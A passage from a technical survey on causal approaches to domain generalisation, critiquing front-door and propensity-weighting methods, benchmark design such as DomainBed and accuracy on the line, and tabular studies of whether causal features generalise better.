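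Bridge replaces these sums with estimates that a network can compute in one pass. It obtains M by applying a small convolutional block to the features, then estimates the averages of X and M by projecting onto a small set of learned basis vectors. It adds both estimates to M and passes the result to the detector. Bridge trains all of these components on the ordinary detection loss.

With these simplifications, most of the front-door argument no longer applies. In the coin example, M differs from X in 10% of samples, and without those samples nobody could separate the effects of M and L. Bridge computes M from the features, so identical features always give the same M. The average over x′ should also be the same for every image, but Bridge estimates it from the image it is processing. The block is perhaps better understood as a learned filter that discards minor variation in the features,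 which could help regardless of what produced the correlation.

Hong and colleagues tested the method on five collections, for example by training on clear daytime scenes and testing on scenes in fog, rain or darkness. It beat the previous best method by 0.4 to 3.8 points of mean average precision. Adding the block to the same pretrained networks gave average gains of 1.8 to 4.5 points, which is stronger evidence that the block itself helps. But the tests mainly vary weather, camera and artistic style, and they don't compare the method with a version designed for a different mechanism.

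### The propensity-weighted estimator

Qin and colleagues, who treat the embedding as a collider, adjust for S by giving each training image a weight. They multiply and divide each term of their adjustment formula, P(Y | C, s) P(s), by P(C | s), which is their propensity score. Since P(Y | C, s) P(C | s) P(s) equals P(Y, C, s), this gives

P(Y | do(C)) = Σ_s P(Y, C, s) / P(C | s).

Each sample has a weight of 1/P(C | S). If 90% of green images show a one and 10% show a zero, each green image of a one gets a weight of about 1.1 and each green image of a zero gets a weight of 10. Both digits then have the same total weight among green images.

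Qin and colleagues have no record of C or S for real photographs, so they approximate both:

1. A Fourier transform splits each image into low frequencies, which carry broad patches of colour and brightness, and high frequencies, which carry edges and fine detail.
2. The model's encoder turns the high-frequency image into features for C and the low-frequency image into features for S.
3. K-means clustering sorts the C features into as many groups as there are labels, and the S features into a number of groups chosen by the researcher.
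4. P(C | S) is the share of images in an S group that fall into a given C group.

Frequency is a crude way to separate C from S. A red digit has red edges, so the high frequencies still contain its colour, and the outline of a large animal is partly a low-frequency pattern. In a sample of coloured MNIST images, the clusters did separate red from green, but there is no such simple check for ordinary photographs.

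The method also trains on mixed images, each of which keeps its own high frequencies but takes part of its low frequencies from another image chosen at random. This data augmentation can help whatever mechanism causes the spurious correlation.

#### Why these weights don't remove the shortcut

The weight of an image depends only on the image, so all its possible labels are weighted equally and the most accurate prediction for it stays the same. A network that sees the whole image still predicts more accurately by using S.

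On Coloured MNIST, the weights would achieve little even if C and S were known exactly. In the original benchmark's pooled training data, colour alone predicts the label with 85% accuracy and shape alone with 75%. Weighting by 1/P(C | S) lowers these figures to 80% and 65%, so colour's lead over shape grows from 10 points to 15. Causal Balancing avoids this problem because it matches images with different labels, which does change P(Y | X). Weights that ignore the label can still influence a network that hasn't fitted its data perfectly, but the adjustment formula doesn't explain that influence.

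#### Scores

Qin and colleagues added their method to the balanced versions of ERM and CORAL. The table gives the means and standard deviations they report over three runs.

| Dataset | Balanced ERM | With weights and mixing | Balanced CORAL | With weights and mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 60.1 ± 1.0 | 62.5 ± 2.5 | 66.6 ± 1.2 | 67.8 ± 1.6 |
| Rotated MNIST | 97.7 ± 0.0 | 98.1 ± 0.2 | 97.7 ± 0.1 | 97.8 ± 0.1 |
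| VLCS | 76.1 ± 0.3 | 77.1 ± 2.2 | 76.4 ± 0.1 | 77.3 ± 1.8 |
| PACS | 85.2 ± 0.4 | 86.3 ± 1.2 | 86.7 ± 0.1 | 87.4 ± 0.4 |
| OfficeHome | 67.1 ± 0.4 | 68.2 ± 0.8 | 69.6 ± 0.2 | 70.1 ± 1.2 |
| TerraIncognita | 48.0 ± 1.7 | 48.2 ± 0.6 | 47.0 ± 1.2 | 48.3 ± 1.3 |
| Average | 72.3 | 73.4 | 74.0 | 74.8 |

All twelve scores rose, which suggests a small real improvement, but only three of the gains exceed the standard deviation across the new method's runs. The comparison also uses a baseline of 85.2% for balanced ERM on PACS, whereas Wang and colleagues reported 86.1%. Correcting this reduces the average gain for ERM from 1.1 points to 0.9. The comparison omits DomainNet.

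Qin and colleagues also removed each part of the method in turn on five of the datasets. Without the mixed images, average accuracy was only about 0.1 points above the balanced baselines. Without the weights, the ERM version fell 0.3 points below its baseline. Only the two parts together gained about a point, which the collider theory doesn't predict.

#### Whether the gain confirms the collider

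Qin and colleagues take the higher accuracy as further confirmation of the collider, but adjusting for S need not lower accuracy under a fork, as the M-bias example showed. Their reasoning would also support rival graphs. Causal Balancing, whose graph doesn't condition on a common effect, raised the accuracy of ERM on the same six datasets from 70.9% to 72.3%, a larger gain than the one the weights added afterwards.

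A fairer test would change only the weights, keeping the network, images and augmentation the same, and would use datasets whose mechanism is known. The penalty experiments on product reviews came close to this design, but none of the DomainBed comparisons described here did.

### What the benchmarks contain

Only data that contain spurious correlations can show whether a method for removing them works. *Spawrious* (2023) points out that, apart from coloured MNIST, the DomainBed datasets focus on new domains rather than spurious correlations. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) likewise notes that in standard benchmarks such as VLCS, domain-specific features don't correlate with the classes. Under diversity shift, as opposed to correlation shift, a model trained on photographs and paintings may do badly on sketches because it has never seen one, even if style never helped it predict the label.

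A spurious correlation must also change enough to do harm. In coloured MNIST, a predictor that uses only colour beats one that uses only shape when colour matches the label in more than 75% of test images. If the match fell from 85% in training to 80% in testing, the colour predictor would still score higher. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024) shows that, for a benchmark to test for causal features, the spurious correlation must reverse in the new domain or its signal must become sufficiently weak relative to the noise.

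In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) show that benchmarks where a spurious correlation reverses in the new domain don't have a strong positive correlation between accuracy in the training domains and accuracy in the new one. Many popular benchmarks do have this pattern, known as "accuracy on the line", and empirical risk minimisation (ERM) often scores highest on them. They conclude that these benchmarks lack the harmful shifts they are supposed to test. If so, ERM's good scores there are not evidence that it resists spurious correlations.

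Averaging can also hide failures. ERM's 51.5% on coloured MNIST is an average over three test domains, including the one where it scored 10.0%. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding coherent subsets of a benchmark's test images where accuracy on the line doesn't hold. Applying it to widely used benchmarks turned up such subsets, so a benchmark can contain harmful correlations that its average score doesn't reveal.

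In simulations that added a spurious correlation to clinical data, *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that domain generalisation methods had a significant advantage over ERM only when the correlation was extreme. In that case, ERM did worse than chance after the correlation flipped. The other methods did better, but still far worse than a model trained without the added correlation.

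#### Information from outside the training domains

Pretraining makes small differences between methods even harder to interpret. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On OfficeHome, training only the last layer gave 67.9% accuracy, while training the whole network gave 65.5%. The pretrained features were therefore more useful than what the network learned from the training domains. With a network pretrained on images without labels, training the whole network did better, with 57.3% accuracy against 43.4% for the last layer alone.

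Researchers can also tune a method to the test domain, even unintentionally. Choosing settings on the test domain raised average accuracy by 1.26 points on three domains of NICO++, a dataset that varies the background of objects. That is more than the average gains of 1.1 and 0.8 points that Qin and colleagues reported. The ranking of ten algorithms changed when Yu and colleagues evaluated them without labelled pretraining and on several test domains per model.

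Newer networks have the same problem on a larger scale. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, warn that training sets collected from the web cover so many domains that they may include the test domain. A high score on sketches is weak evidence of generalisation if the network was trained on many sketches.

### Whether causal features help at all

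Tables of named variables allow a more direct test, because researchers can decide column by column what counts as a cause. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, used 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They sorted the features using published research and expert advice:

- **Causal:** The feature almost certainly affects the label, and the reverse is hard to argue.
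- **Arguably causal:** This larger set adds features that plausibly affect the label, and those where the influence may run both ways.
- **Anti-causal:** The label almost certainly affects the feature, and the reverse is hard to argue.

For predicting a diabetes diagnosis, for example, the causal features were education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity was only arguably causal, because it raises the risk of diabetes but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. High blood pressure was anti-causal.

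In all 16 tasks, allowing for error bars, models using all the features had the highest accuracy in both the training domains and the new domain. Models using the arguably causal features came next, and those using only the causal features came last. In seven tasks, the models using only causal features did little more than predict the most common label.

The causal features didn't make accuracy more stable either. In seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less from the training domains to the new one when models used all features. The drop was smaller with causal features only for hospital mortality, and there only because the models predicted the majority label. Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks where Nastl and Hardt could test this.

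Algorithms designed to find invariant relations, including IRM, didn't beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features on any of the eight tasks that had enough training domains. Causal discovery algorithms rarely identified any causes of the label.

#### Checks for misclassified features

Nastl and Hardt may have put some features in the wrong group, so they trained 460,000 more models to check. They removed single features from the causal set, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets per task. No subset clearly beat the full set of features, except in ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a student answers a question correctly. The subsets that did all lacked the skill that the question tests, such as rounding. That skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, so the exception doesn't favour causal features.

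They offer one possible explanation for the results. They argue that if each domain is a reweighted version of the others, and every combination of features and label keeps a positive weight, the classifier with the lowest error in one domain also has the lowest error in the rest. This is true if the weights depend only on the features. It can fail if they also depend on the label, as in coloured MNIST, where every combination of digit, colour and label occurs in each domain but the best way to predict the label from colour reverses between domains.

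Nastl and Hardt also question whether causal relations are as universal as machine learning researchers assume. They mention that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California.

### Replies to Nastl and Hardt

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the three datasets where causal features had done worst compared with all features. Many of the features classed as causal, including place of birth and race in the income task, had the largest changes in their relation to the label. That relation hardly changed for many non-causal features. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the features were misclassified or that unmeasured confounders were present. A feature's relation to the label could also change because another cause of the label, such as education, is distributed differently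 in the new domain.

They illustrate the role of shifts with the equation

y = ax + s bᵀr + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r is a vector of features they call non-causal, and s is 1 in training. A regression on all features did better when s stayed at 1, and a regression on x alone did better when s became −1. If x and r are independent and average zero, the extra squared error is proportional to (s − 1)² with all features and to s² with x alone. Dropping r therefore helps only if s falls below 1/2, which means that the relation must lose more than half its strength. But r helps to determine y in this equation, so it is itself a cause. The experiment shows the benefit of dropping unstable features, whether or not they are causal.

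Machlanski and colleagues point out on the accompanying poster that a causal feature may be of little use if its measurements have a low signal-to-noise ratio. A spurious feature with a strong signal can then remain the better predictor after a moderate shift. Symptoms, for instance, can predict an illness well without causing it.

#### A fork as the explanation

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) attributes the success of ERM to hidden common causes whose distribution changes between domains. State policies, for example, may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. A non-causal feature can then improve predictions by carrying information about the hidden cause. This agrees with the fork dataset, where using S helped when L became more common. Adding such features reduced the error in the paper's simulations. On real tabular data, XGBoost, a standard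 method, averaged 77.0% in new domains with all features, 76.7% with only the arguably causal ones and 69.9% with only the causal ones.

Their evidence that real data contain this kind of fork is weaker. They found that P(X), P(Y), P(X | Y) and P(Y | X) differ between domains, but a filter on features and labels that varies by domain can also change all four. Some of the measurements can't be right. For diabetes, they estimate that knowing the domain adds 2.13 units of information about the label once the features are known, but a yes-or-no label can carry at most one bit.

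Their theory has a gap too. They derive that, under a hidden common cause,

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(H; Y | E) − I(H; Y | Ŷ),

where I is mutual information, Ŷ is the prediction and H is the embedding. They conclude that a model should learn relations specific to each domain. But suppose L is always 1 in one domain and always 0 in another equally common one, the feature copies L, and the label is 1 only if both are 1. The feature predicts the label perfectly in the pooled data, so the left side can be one bit. Nothing varies within either domain, so the right side is zero. The advice to collect proxies for hidden causes doesn't depend on this formula.

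#### Using a few labels from the new domain

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* gives two reasons why ERM often beats invariant methods. The training domains may not reveal which features are invariant, and the invariant features may predict poorly in the particular domain where the model will be used.

The paper then considers the case where researchers have some labelled samples from the new domain. In its skin cancer example, a model should perhaps use only the causes of the disease if skin tone changes how one symptom looks. If another symptom looks the same in both populations, adding it could improve the predictions. Researchers can train one model for each plausible set of features and use the new samples to choose between them.

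For linear regression, the number of new samples needed to match the best candidate model is roughly proportional to log(M)/Δ, where M is the number of candidates and Δ is the smallest difference in error between the best candidate and any other. No algorithm can reliably match the best candidate with far fewer samples. Large shifts tend to produce large differences in error, so causal knowledge is easiest to use when the new domain differs greatly from the old ones.
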